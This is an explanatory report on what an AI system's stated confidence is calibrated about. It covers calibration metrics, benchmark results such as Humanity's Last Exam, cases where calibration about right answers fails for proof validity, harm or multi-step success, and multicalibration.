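# What an AI system's stated confidence should be calibrated about

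## What does it mean for a confidence number to be calibrated?

Calibration is a property of probability forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain, on 20% of the days for which she forecast 20%, and so on. Statisticians and psychologists have studied calibration for decades. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can answer a chemistry question, for example, and add that it is 90% confident in its answer.

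A confidence number matters to the overseer, meaning whoever has to decide what to do with the answer. This may be a user, a company's reviewer, or sometimes another program. Accuracy alone does not help the overseer much. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them flags its mistakes.

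The usual definition is short. A system is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it attaches confidence p, a share p are correct:

Pr(c = 1 | confidence = p) = p

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The definition applies to collections of answers, so a single wrong answer given at 90% confidence doesn't show that the system is miscalibrated, since one in ten answers at that confidence should be wrong.

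Suppose two systems give the same answers to the same 100 questions, and 60 of the answers are right. System A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. System B gives 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Both systems are perfectly calibrated, but B's numbers are more useful to an overseer who has time to check only 50 answers. Checking the 50 that B marked 0.3 catches 35 of the 40 errors. A's numbers don't distinguish between answers, so the overseer can only pick 50 at random, which catches about 20 errors.

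### What the definition leaves open

The formula looks complete, and it isn't. Three things have to be filled in before anyone can test it.

One is the *target*, the event whose probability the number is supposed to give. In the formula, it appears only as the letter c. "Correct" might mean that the final answer matches an answer key, or that every step leading to it is valid. For a system doing a long job, success might mean that the whole job gets done, or that nobody is harmed along the way. These events happen at different rates, so one number cannot in general be the right probability for all of them.

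Then there is the *population*, the set of cases over which someone counts. Take the 50 answers that B marked 0.9. System A marked the same answers 0.6, and 90% of them are right, so on this half A is underconfident by 30 points. On the other half it is overconfident by 30 points. A is calibrated on the 100 questions and on neither half of them. A calibration figure therefore belongs to a system and a population together, and an overseer whose own questions come in a different mix cannot simply carry it over. (Multicalibration, a stronger property, demands calibration inside each of many groups at once.)

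The last is the *information state*, which is what the system has seen when it gives its number. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two such states for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Before the working starts, the model has only the prompt x, so its confidence should match P(c = 1 | x), the chance that an attempt at this prompt succeeds. Afterwards it also has the working z and a finished answer ŷ, so its confidence should match P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ), the chance that this particular answer is right. Suppose a model solves a problem on six attempts out of ten. Its confidence should be 0.6 before an attempt. Afterwards, the right number might be 0.95 if the final check succeeded, or 0.1 if a step in the middle was doubtful.

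Systems A and B could be the same system at two different times. If all 100 questions are equally hard for it, the best it can do before starting is to state 0.6 for every question. By the time it finishes, it has learned enough to state 0.9 for some and 0.3 for the others.

This report is about stated confidence, a probability that the system writes out. Researchers also estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its words, or from how often its answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

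### How to score a set of confidences

The most common score is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, acc_m is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf_m is the bin's average confidence. A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. System A has one point on the diagonal, at 0.6, and System B has two, at 0.3 and 0.9.

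Both therefore have an ECE of 0, the best possible score. This is a problem with ECE because, as Finlay and colleagues note, a model that predicts its average accuracy for every example can look well calibrated even though its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

The choice of bins also affects ECE. Suppose System C reverses B's numbers, giving 0.3 to the 50 mostly right answers and 0.9 to the 50 mostly wrong ones. With ten bins, its ECE is a very poor 0.6. With one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE is 0. Nobody would use one bin, but the choice between ten and twenty also changes the result, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify it. Small samples, by contrast, tend to raise ECE. A perfectly calibrated system that gives 50 answers at 0.9 will get exactly 45 of them right less than one time in five, so its measured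 ECE will usually be above 0 by chance alone.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − c_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. If an answer's true chance of being right is q and the system states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term penalizes miscalibration and is zero when p = q. The second term doesn't depend on p and is small only when q is near 0 or 1. So the score rewards a system for separating answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't, as well as for stating accurate probabilities. System A scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. System B scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on one half and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on the other, which averages to 0.15.

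AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only the sorting. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For A, every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. For B, there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,575 pairs, the wrong answer does in 75, and 750 are ties, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81.

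AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence numbers, so it stays the same when a system inflates all of them by the same amount. For example, System D gives the same answers as System B but adds 0.1 to each confidence number. D therefore claims certainty on 50 answers, five of which are wrong, but has the same AUROC as B.

| System | Confidence on the two halves (90% right, 30% right) | ECE, ten bins | Brier | AUROC |
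|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9, 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| D | 1.0, 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.81 |

An overseer couldn't use any single column to rank these four sensibly for every purpose. The Brier score comes closest, but it barely separates B from D, and the difference between them could matter a lot to an overseer who acts without checking whenever the system reports certainty.

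### What Humanity's Last Exam measures

Researchers usually test whether a model's confidence is calibrated about a closed-form final answer, such as a number, a name or a multiple-choice letter. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions across more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the test procedure in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Testers prompt the model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares the answer with the key and extracts the confidence score. It is instructed to enter 100 if the response contains no score, so a missing score is treated as certainty.

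The calibration error on this benchmark is the root mean square of the binned gaps, meaning the square root of the average squared gap. Large gaps count for more than they do in ECE, and the result is never smaller than ECE on the same bins, so the two measures are not directly comparable.

The model gives its confidence number after its explanation and answer, so the number should reflect the information it has at that point. Strictly, the target is whether o3-mini judges the answer to match the key, which is not quite the same as whether the answer is right. The benchmark's own audit estimated that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of the public questions. When the key is wrong, a model that is rightly sure of its answer will be scored as overconfident.

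Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and its partners, accepted only questions that a panel of leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, had failed to answer correctly (on multiple-choice questions, one model was allowed a lucky guess). Contributors logged more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions. Suppose a panel model was right on 80% of those attempts and stated 80% confidence each time. It would have been calibrated on the attempts but overconfident by nearly 80 points on the accepted questions. Some of GPT-4o's reported calibration error of 89, at an accuracy of 2.7%, therefore comes from the filter. The effect should be weaker for models that were not on the panel. GPT-5, which came out later, had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50.

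By late November 2026 the scores were much higher. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, the top entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The second and third entries had nearly the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51. A model with only 20.3% accuracy had a calibration error of 34, lower than the leader's. Less accurate models do mostly have large calibration errors, but accuracy alone does not determine how well calibrated a model is.

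The leaderboard doesn't show whether the model with the error of 20 is the one to trust. It has no Brier score or AUROC, and a model that attached 46% to every answer would have had an error close to 0. The 20 could reflect a real ability to tell good answers from bad ones, or just a habit of stating lower confidence. Scale Labs explains that a well-calibrated model should show an average confidence similar to its accuracy. System C meets this condition, which is weaker than calibration.

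Most developers don't publish even this much. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of benchmark results for each family but no calibration results.

### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

If the population of questions matters as much as the example suggests, the same model should look overconfident on one test and underconfident on another. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a preregistered study of eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Pooled over six question sets, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%,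 but nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading questions.

Those sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty varies. The model gets a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and then states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American actuarial tables give the real probability, so the researchers don't have to wait for outcomes or count them in bins. For the hardest case, within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the real probability was 9.6%. For within 20 years, they stated 80.5% on average, while the real probability was 92.0%.

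Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have known about it in people since the 1970s. Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder. System A is the extreme case because its confidence does not change at all, so it is 30 points too low on the easy half and 30 points too high on the hard half.

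Some of the eleven models were close to that extreme. For Claude Haiku 3, each extra point of difficulty added almost exactly one point of overconfidence, so its stated confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The five reasoning models did far better. Their stated confidence on LifeEval correlated with the real probability at 0.94 on average, compared with 0.48 for the six ordinary chat models, and their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150.

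The pooled figure of nine points has several limitations. In HaluEval, one of the six sets, models rate answers that someone else supplied, about half of them deliberately false, which is a different task from rating their own answers. The analysis also includes only questions that every model answered in a usable format, which cut the logic set from 230 questions to 86. And adding easy questions could shrink the nine-point figure or reverse its sign. The pattern across difficulty is more robust than the average, though all of these models are now well behind the frontier.

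### Why a hallucination rate is something else

One widely quoted statistic of late 2026 sounds like a calibration measure and involves no stated probabilities at all. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*, and which lets a model decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate", as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, is

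incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it answered wrongly, partially or not at all. In the version of the test launched in October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

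An overseer who will take any answer at face value should care about these large differences in behaviour, but they are not differences in calibration. Systems A and B answer all 100 questions and get 40 wrong, so each has a hallucination rate of 100%, yet each has an ECE of 0. A system that gets 60 questions right, gets two wrong and declines 38 has a hallucination rate of 5%, but if it gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, its confidence is about 47 points too low.

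A rule for when to answer connects the two. The benchmark's main score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a refusal. Answering therefore raises the expected score if p − (1 − p) is above zero, that is, if the chance p of being right is better than even. Suppose B follows that rule and declines the 50 questions it marked 0.3, leaving 45 right, five wrong and 50 not attempted. Its hallucination rate drops from 100% to 9% and its net score doubles from 20 to 40, though none of its probabilities have changed. System A gives every question 0.6, so the rule can only have it answer all of them or none.

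## Why can a system be calibrated about one thing and wrong about another?

Calibration about right answers requires only that a system's confidence match how often its answers are right. An overseer may still read the confidence number as the chance that the argument is valid, or that the answer is safe to use. How wrong that reading is depends on how often the answer is right but the argument is invalid or the answer is unsafe, or vice versa.

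Write A for the event the system is calibrated about and B for the event the overseer cares about. Among the cases at confidence p,

Pr(B | p) − p = Pr(B without A | p) − Pr(A without B | p)

Cases where both A and B happen add equally to Pr(B | p) and to p, so they cancel when we subtract one from the other. The stated confidence p is therefore calibrated about B only if, at every level of confidence, A happens without B as often as B happens without A. Calibration about A doesn't guarantee this.

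### Right answers with invalid proofs

Suppose that a valid proof guarantees a right answer, but a right answer can also follow an invalid proof. Then "B without A" never happens, and the formula shrinks to

p − Pr(valid proof | p) = Pr(right answer, invalid proof | p)

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.9, and 90 are right. Of those 90, 54 have valid proofs. The other 36 have flawed proofs that still reach the right answer, for example because two mistakes offset each other or because the proof skipped a case that happened not to matter. As a probability that the proof is valid, 0.9 is too high by 0.36. These 36 answers account for the whole overstatement, since a confidence of 0.9 already allows for the ten wrong ones.

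This error always makes the confidence too high, never too low, so the expected calibration error for validity is the overall share of cases with a right answer and an invalid proof. The confidence is still useful as an upper limit on the chance that a proof is valid. If a system is calibrated about its answers, at most 30% of the answers it marks 0.3 can have valid proofs.

Can the overseer repair the number by multiplying it? In the example, 54 of the 90 right answers have valid proofs, which is 60%, and 0.6 × 0.9 gives the correct 0.54. The same factor works at every level of confidence if validity is independent of confidence among the right answers. In that case

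Pr(valid | p) = Pr(valid | right, p) × Pr(right | p) = c × p

with the same c throughout. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey a branch of machine learning with the same structure. Medical records list a disease only for some of the people who have it. If doctors diagnosed the same share c of all patients with the disease, the chance of a diagnosis would always be c times the chance of the disease, and dividing by c would recover the chance of the disease. But whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on income and on how severe the symptoms are. The share then varies from patient to patient, and no single factor works.

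The same thing can happen with proofs. If the system also gives 100 answers at 0.5, of which 50 are right but only 10 have valid proofs, multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.30 for these answers, three times the real rate. Over all 200 answers, 64 of the 140 right ones have valid proofs, which suggests a factor of about 0.46. This turns 0.9 into 0.41 and 0.5 into 0.23, but the real rates are 0.54 and 0.10. The corrected numbers have the right average but are off by 0.13 at both levels. A separate correction for each level would work, but finding it means checking proofs at each level, which amounts to calibrating the system again for validity.

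Answers given with higher confidence can even be less likely to have valid proofs. Suppose the system also gives 100 answers at 0.7, of which 70 are right and 63 have valid proofs. That is 63%, against 54% for the answers at 0.9. This could happen if the system is most confident in answers it has memorized and writes careless proofs for them. An overseer who checked the least confident answers first would rightly start with those at 0.5, but would then check those at 0.7 before those at 0.9, although more of the answers at 0.9 have invalid proofs. If the share of right answers that have valid proofs stays constant or rises with confidence, then answers with higher confidence are still more likely to have valid proofs.

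### Right answers that do harm

Neither correctness nor harmlessness implies the other. Correct instructions for making a poison can do a lot of harm, and a wrong answer in a pub quiz does none. So if 90 of 100 answers are right, anywhere from none to all 100 of them could be harmful.

Suppose the overseer has also measured the rate of harm, h, among the answers at confidence p. This still doesn't settle how many answers are both right and harmful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) points out, the probability of "A and B" is not a function of the probability of A and the probability of B. The two numbers only give bounds, known as the Boole–Fréchet inequalities:

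max(0, p + h − 1) ≤ Pr(right and harmful | p) ≤ min(p, h)

The upper bound holds because the overlap can't be larger than either event. The lower bound holds because two events whose probabilities sum to more than 1 must overlap. Nobody can tighten these bounds without more information. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) gives explicit constructions that reach these bounds and those for more general combinations of events.

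Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, 90 of them are right, and five of the 100 are harmful. Anywhere from none to all five of the harmful answers could be right. If all five are wrong, a reviewer who throws out every wrong answer also removes every harmful one. If all five are right, the same reviewer removes none of them, and the share of harmful answers rises from 5% to 5.6%.

With 20 harmful answers instead of five, the lower bound becomes 0.9 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.1, so at least ten of the harmful answers must be right. At a given rate of harm, the more accurate a system is, the less of the harm can come from its mistakes.

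Filtering by confidence can increase the share of harmful answers. Suppose that 20 of the 100 answers at 0.9 are harmful, but only four of another 100 answers at 0.5, because faulty instructions mostly fail. An overseer who accepts only the answers at 0.9 raises the share of harmful answers from 12% to 20%. For medical advice, where much of the harm comes from errors, the same filter might well reduce that share. The overseer can't tell which situation applies from confidence in correctness alone.

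### Thirty steps at 0.98

Suppose a system writes 30-step proofs and gives every step a confidence of 0.98. At each position, 98% of the steps are valid, so the system is perfectly calibrated about steps. How likely is it that every step in a proof is valid?

Picture 100 of these proofs. Each of the 30 steps fails in two of them, which makes 60 faulty steps in all. If the faulty steps all fall in the same two proofs, the other 98 are flawless. If no proof contains more than one, they spoil 60 proofs and leave 40. The general bounds for n steps with probabilities p₁ to pₙ are

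max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ Pr(all valid) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

Suppose a system solves problems in 30 steps, states 98% confidence in each step, and gets each step right 98% of the time. Its step-level confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the chance that all 30 steps are right could be anywhere from 30 × 0.98 − 29 = 0.40 to 0.98. If errors are independent, the chance is 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55. It would be higher if errors bunched together, which could happen if some problems were hard from start to finish or if one misreading spoiled everything after it. It would be lower if errors were spread across problems, which could happen if most problems had a single difficult step that came at a different place each time.

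Logicians state the lower bound in terms of uncertainty, which is 1 minus probability. The uncertainty of a conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Patrick Suppes. If thirty premises each have an uncertainty of 0.02, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 0.60. In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, the uncertainties add up to 1. With 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, but the probability that every ticket loses is 0.

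When the target is high, an overseer who doesn't assume that errors are independent needs only slightly more reliable steps. To be 90% sure that a proof is flawless, the overseer needs each step to have about a 0.9965 probability of being correct if errors are independent, and about 0.9967 however the errors fall. Assuming independence can, however, greatly underestimate the share of flawless proofs when errors cluster in the same proofs.

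A small change to the target changes the answer a lot. Suppose the overseer tolerates one faulty step per proof. A proof now fails only if it has at least two errors, so 60 errors can spoil at most 30 proofs, and the chance of success lies between 0.70 and 1. The arrangement with at most one error per proof, which was the worst for flawless proofs, is now the best because all 100 proofs pass. Salako's results also cover this kind of target (at least k of n events).

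The chance that the conclusion is right can also differ from the chance that every step is valid, because the conclusion may not depend on every step. If ten of the 30 steps are side remarks and the other 20 are enough to establish the answer, the answer has at least a 1 − 20 × 0.02 = 0.60 chance of being right. The chance that all 30 steps are valid could still be 0.40.

The multiplication is exact if the number for each step is the probability that it is valid *given that every earlier step is valid*, and the system is calibrated about that probability. By the chain rule, the product of the 30 numbers is then the probability of a flawless proof, even if the steps aren't independent. So 0.98 per step means 0.55 for the whole proof if the testers count only proofs with no errors before that step. If they count all proofs, the probability for the whole proof could be anywhere from 0.40 to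 0.98.

Confidence in a final answer also doesn't show which reasoning step is at fault, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*.

### Errors that cancel

A system can also be miscalibrated when the population changes but the target stays the same, as System A was on each half of its questions. Suppose another system answers two groups of 100 questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. It gets 95 right in the first group and 65 in the second. Overall it is right on 160 of 200, or 80%, so its ECE is 0. But its confidence is 0.15 too low in the first group and 0.15 too high in the second. If 80% of the overseer's questions come from the harder group, the system will be right only 71% of the time.

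*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that answers questions about US state capitals and supplies citations for theorems in functional analysis. The model could be underconfident about the capitals and overconfident about the citations, yet perfectly calibrated over the two together.

Checking calibration for each group separately helps, but predictions can still be wrong for smaller groups within it. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a lender that assigns every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The predictions would be perfectly calibrated for that community, but its creditworthy members would be refused loans. Requiring calibration for every possible subgroup would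 fix this, but it would essentially require perfect predictions, which no one can learn from a limited sample. Multicalibration is a compromise that requires calibration for a chosen collection of groups.

The size of the hidden error has a name, the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use a standard result that splits the expected Brier score into three parts: miscalibration, grouping loss and the randomness that no forecaster could remove. If the questions within each group are equally hard, the split for the example is

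0.16 = 0 + 0.0225 + 0.1375

The grouping loss, 0.0225, is the variance of the true probabilities among answers with the same stated confidence, here 0.15². The system could eliminate it by stating 0.95 for one group and 0.65 for the other. This loss can't be detected from the total score alone, because a system facing 200 questions that each really had an 80% chance of being answered correctly would also be expected to score 0.16, with no room to improve.

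Perez-Lebel and colleagues also show that dividing the cases into groups and comparing the groups' accuracy gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, because differences within the groups stay hidden. If an overseer finds real differences in accuracy between groups at the same stated confidence, there is a problem, but finding none may just mean the overseer picked the wrong groups.

The groups that matter may not have labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, built an artificial dataset with three clusters of cases. The stated confidence is correct in the first cluster, but the true log-odds of success are one unit higher than it implies in the second and one unit lower in the third. At a stated confidence of 0.8, the true success rates are about 0.80, 0.92 and 0.60. If the clusters are equally common, the pooled rate is 0.77. A reliability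 diagram would show a gap of three percentage points at that level, although the second cluster is off by 12 points and the third by 20.

### Where calibration carries over

If a system is calibrated about whether its answers are right, it is also calibrated about whether they are wrong. Among answers given 0.9 confidence, a tenth are wrong, so 0.1 is the correct probability of an error. More generally, calibration carries over to any target that is a fixed function of the original one. If the original target is whether an answer is right, the only events this covers are that the answer is right, that it is wrong, and trivial events that always or never happen.

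Calibration can also carry over from one thing to another when the confidence is 0 or 1. If every step given confidence 1 is valid, a proof made only of such steps is valid. And if no answer given confidence 0 is right, none of those answers has a valid proof.

A system that gives probabilities for several outcomes can be calibrated about many more things. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car whose image classifier chooses between "no creature", "person" and "animal". The classifier may give "no creature" a probability of 0.9 for two images, but assign the remaining 0.1 to a person in one and an animal in the other. The car might need to act differently in the two cases, but a test of confidence in the top answer treats them as the same. Calibration of the whole list is a stronger requirement.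 Among all cases with the same list of probabilities, every outcome must occur at its stated rate. The paper shows that the predictions are then also calibrated for every problem derived from the outcome and the prediction. For example, the probability of "a living thing" is the sum of the probabilities of a person and an animal.

Calibrating each outcome separately isn't enough for this. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, point out that a classifier can be calibrated about cats and calibrated about dogs while the sum of the two is far off for "cat or dog". Here is a case with four equally common kinds of image:

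| Stated: cat | Stated: dog | Stated sum | Actual: cat | Actual: dog | Actual: cat or dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

When the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.2, the image shows a cat 20% of the time. When it gives 0.4, the rate is 40%, and the same holds for dogs. But the image shows a cat or a dog 60% of the time, whether the two probabilities add up to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. Calibrating the full list of probabilities would prevent this, but Gopalan and colleagues prove that even testing for such calibration takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of labels.

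Calibration carries over from groups to a mixture of them, but not necessarily from the mixture to each group. If a system is calibrated in each of two groups, it is calibrated in any mixture of them, because both groups already have the right success rate at every confidence level. This holds even if the overseer doesn't know the proportions or they change from week to week.

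## What does multicalibration guarantee, and for which quantities?

A system that is calibrated in each of several groups is also calibrated in mixtures of those groups, so an overseer would like it to be calibrated in as many groups as possible. But calibration in every conceivable group would require perfect predictions, so someone has to decide which groups count. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration in 2018 as a safeguard against algorithms that neglect parts of the population. They start from a dispute between a forecaster and an auditor.

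An auditor who has seen the outcomes can always find a group of people who did better than the forecaster predicted. The forecaster may have overlooked something about them, or they may have been lucky. If 80 of 100 answers at 0.8 confidence are right, the system was 20 points underconfident on those 80, and no honest forecaster could have avoided it. So Hébert-Johnson and colleagues count a group only if a simple computation could have picked out its members from the available data before the outcomes were known. They call such groups *computationally identifiable*. For a language model, "questions in French about drug doses" would qualify because a short program can check the language and topic, but "questions the model got wrong" would not, because picking them out takes the answer key.

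The collection can still be very large. One of the paper's examples contains every group defined by the values of four attributes. With 50 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 3.7 million such groups, and each question belongs to 230,300 of them.

### How much error each group may have

Write q for the true chance that an answer is right and p for the system's confidence in it. A system is calibrated on a group S, within a tolerance α, if at every level of confidence p

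|p − average of q among members of S at confidence p| ≤ α

Before testing a group, the tester may set aside up to a fraction α of it. The system is multicalibrated on a collection of groups if it passes the test for every one of them. Nobody can observe q, but in a large enough set of answers, the fraction that are right is close to the average of q.

The allowance is for levels that contain few answers. With a tolerance of 0.1 and ten bins, the working version of the definition ignores any bin that holds less than 1% of the group. In a group of 1,000 answers, it ignores bins with fewer than ten answers, so fewer than 100 answers go unchecked in total.

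The tolerance applies to each bin's own members, however small a share of the population they are. Otherwise a system could make large errors on a group and still meet the tolerance by spreading its confidences over many levels, because the error at each level would be tiny as a share of the population.

Some later work does weight errors by group size. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), by Collina and colleagues, multiplies each group's ECE by its share of the population and takes the largest result. A limit of 0.01 on this measure allows an ECE of 0.02 in a group with half the population and 0.1 in a group with a tenth of it. A group with 1% of the population could have an ECE of 1, the maximum, so the limit doesn't protect that group at all. An overseer told that a system has a "multicalibration error of 0.01" should ask whether the measure weights errors by group size.

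### Correcting one patch at a time

The 2018 algorithm is short. Call the members of one group at one level of confidence a patch.

1. Start with any confidences, for example 0.5 for every answer.
2. Look for a patch that is large enough to count and whose average confidence differs from its share of right answers by more than the tolerance.
3. Shift every confidence in the patch by that gap, stopping at 0 or 1.
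4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such patch is left, then give all the answers in each bin the bin's average confidence.

The system described earlier gave a confidence of 0.8 to two equal groups of questions and got 95% right in one and 65% in the other. The algorithm finds a gap of 0.15 in the easier group and raises the confidence there to 0.95. That group holds half of all the answers, so the expected Brier score falls by 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125. Lowering the confidence in the harder group to 0.65 removes another 0.01125. The total reduction of 0.0225 equals the grouping loss given earlier.

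Why does the algorithm stop? Take a patch that contains a share m of all answers, and let g be the average of q − p within it. Adding g to a confidence changes that answer's squared distance from the truth by

(q − p)² − (q − p − g)² = 2g(q − p) − g²

The average of q − p over the patch is g, so the average drop there is 2g² − g² = g². Over the whole population, the mean squared error falls by m × g², or by more if any confidence is stopped at 0 or 1, since that brings it closer to q. The mean squared error can't go below zero, so the corrections have to end.

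The argument also limits the number of corrections. If every confidence starts at 0.5, the mean squared distance from the truth is at most 0.25. If each patch holds at least 1% of the answers and has a gap above 0.1, each correction reduces that mean by more than 0.0001, so there are fewer than 2,500 corrections, regardless of the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues get a similar bound, with a larger constant, when the averages are estimated instead of exact.

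An overseer could recalibrate each group separately if the groups never overlapped, but when they do, correcting one can miscalibrate another. For example, a system might give 0.7 to every question in a set with equal numbers of four kinds of question, where the groups are French questions, medical questions and all questions together.

| | French medical | English medical | French legal | English legal | Mean squared error |
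|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of a right answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | |
| Confidence at the start | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0200 |
| Lower French questions to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0150 |
| Lower medical questions at 0.6 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0125 |
| Raise medical questions at 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0025 |
| Raise French questions at 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

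At the start, the medical questions are calibrated because the stated confidence of 0.7 matches their average accuracy, but the French questions are not. Correcting the French questions splits the medical questions into two confidence levels, both miscalibrated. Correcting those levels then makes the French questions miscalibrated again, but the squared error falls at every step.

The same fact means that a predictor can be made multicalibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any existing predictor, such as a neural network, can be made multicalibrated while raising its mean squared error by less than 6α. If the corrections change the predictions a lot, the result is more accurate than the original.

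### What it costs, and whom it leaves out

The main expense is labelling answers as right or wrong. If a patch's accuracy is near 80%, estimating it to within five points with 95% confidence takes about 250 labelled answers. Twenty groups with ten confidence levels each make 200 patches, which require up to 50,000 labels, or fewer if the groups overlap. If a group makes up 2% of the questions and a tenth of its answers fall at the confidence level of interest, a random sample would need about 125,000 labelled answers to include 250 from that patch. An overseer who sorts the answers by group and confidence before having them labelled needs only the 250.

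The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it grows much faster as the allowed error ε shrinks. Plain calibration needs only about 1/ε² labels, enough to estimate the system's average accuracy, which it can then state as its confidence in every answer. Collina and colleagues prove that multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ in the worst case, if the number of groups may grow as the error shrinks. Halving the error then takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for plain calibration. The proven rate for the 2018 algorithm on the same measure was 1/ε⁷, at which halving the error takes 128 times as many. For a fixed list of k groups, the rate returns to 1/ε², but multiplied by a factor of up to 2^k, the number of possible combinations of group memberships.

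Repeatedly checking against the same sample can also mislead the algorithm. Each correction changes which answers sit at which level, so the next check depends on earlier results, and the algorithm may start "correcting" patches that look wrong only by chance. To limit this, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues put an intermediary between the algorithm and the sample. The algorithm submits its current average for a patch, and the intermediary returns a number only if that average is far off. Otherwise, it reports only that the average is close enough. The intermediary uses methods from differential privacy, which limit how much any single labelled example can influence the result.

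Computing time is harder to reduce. The basic algorithm searches every group in the collection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a method that is much faster for every collection would also solve a learning problem researchers believe is hard.

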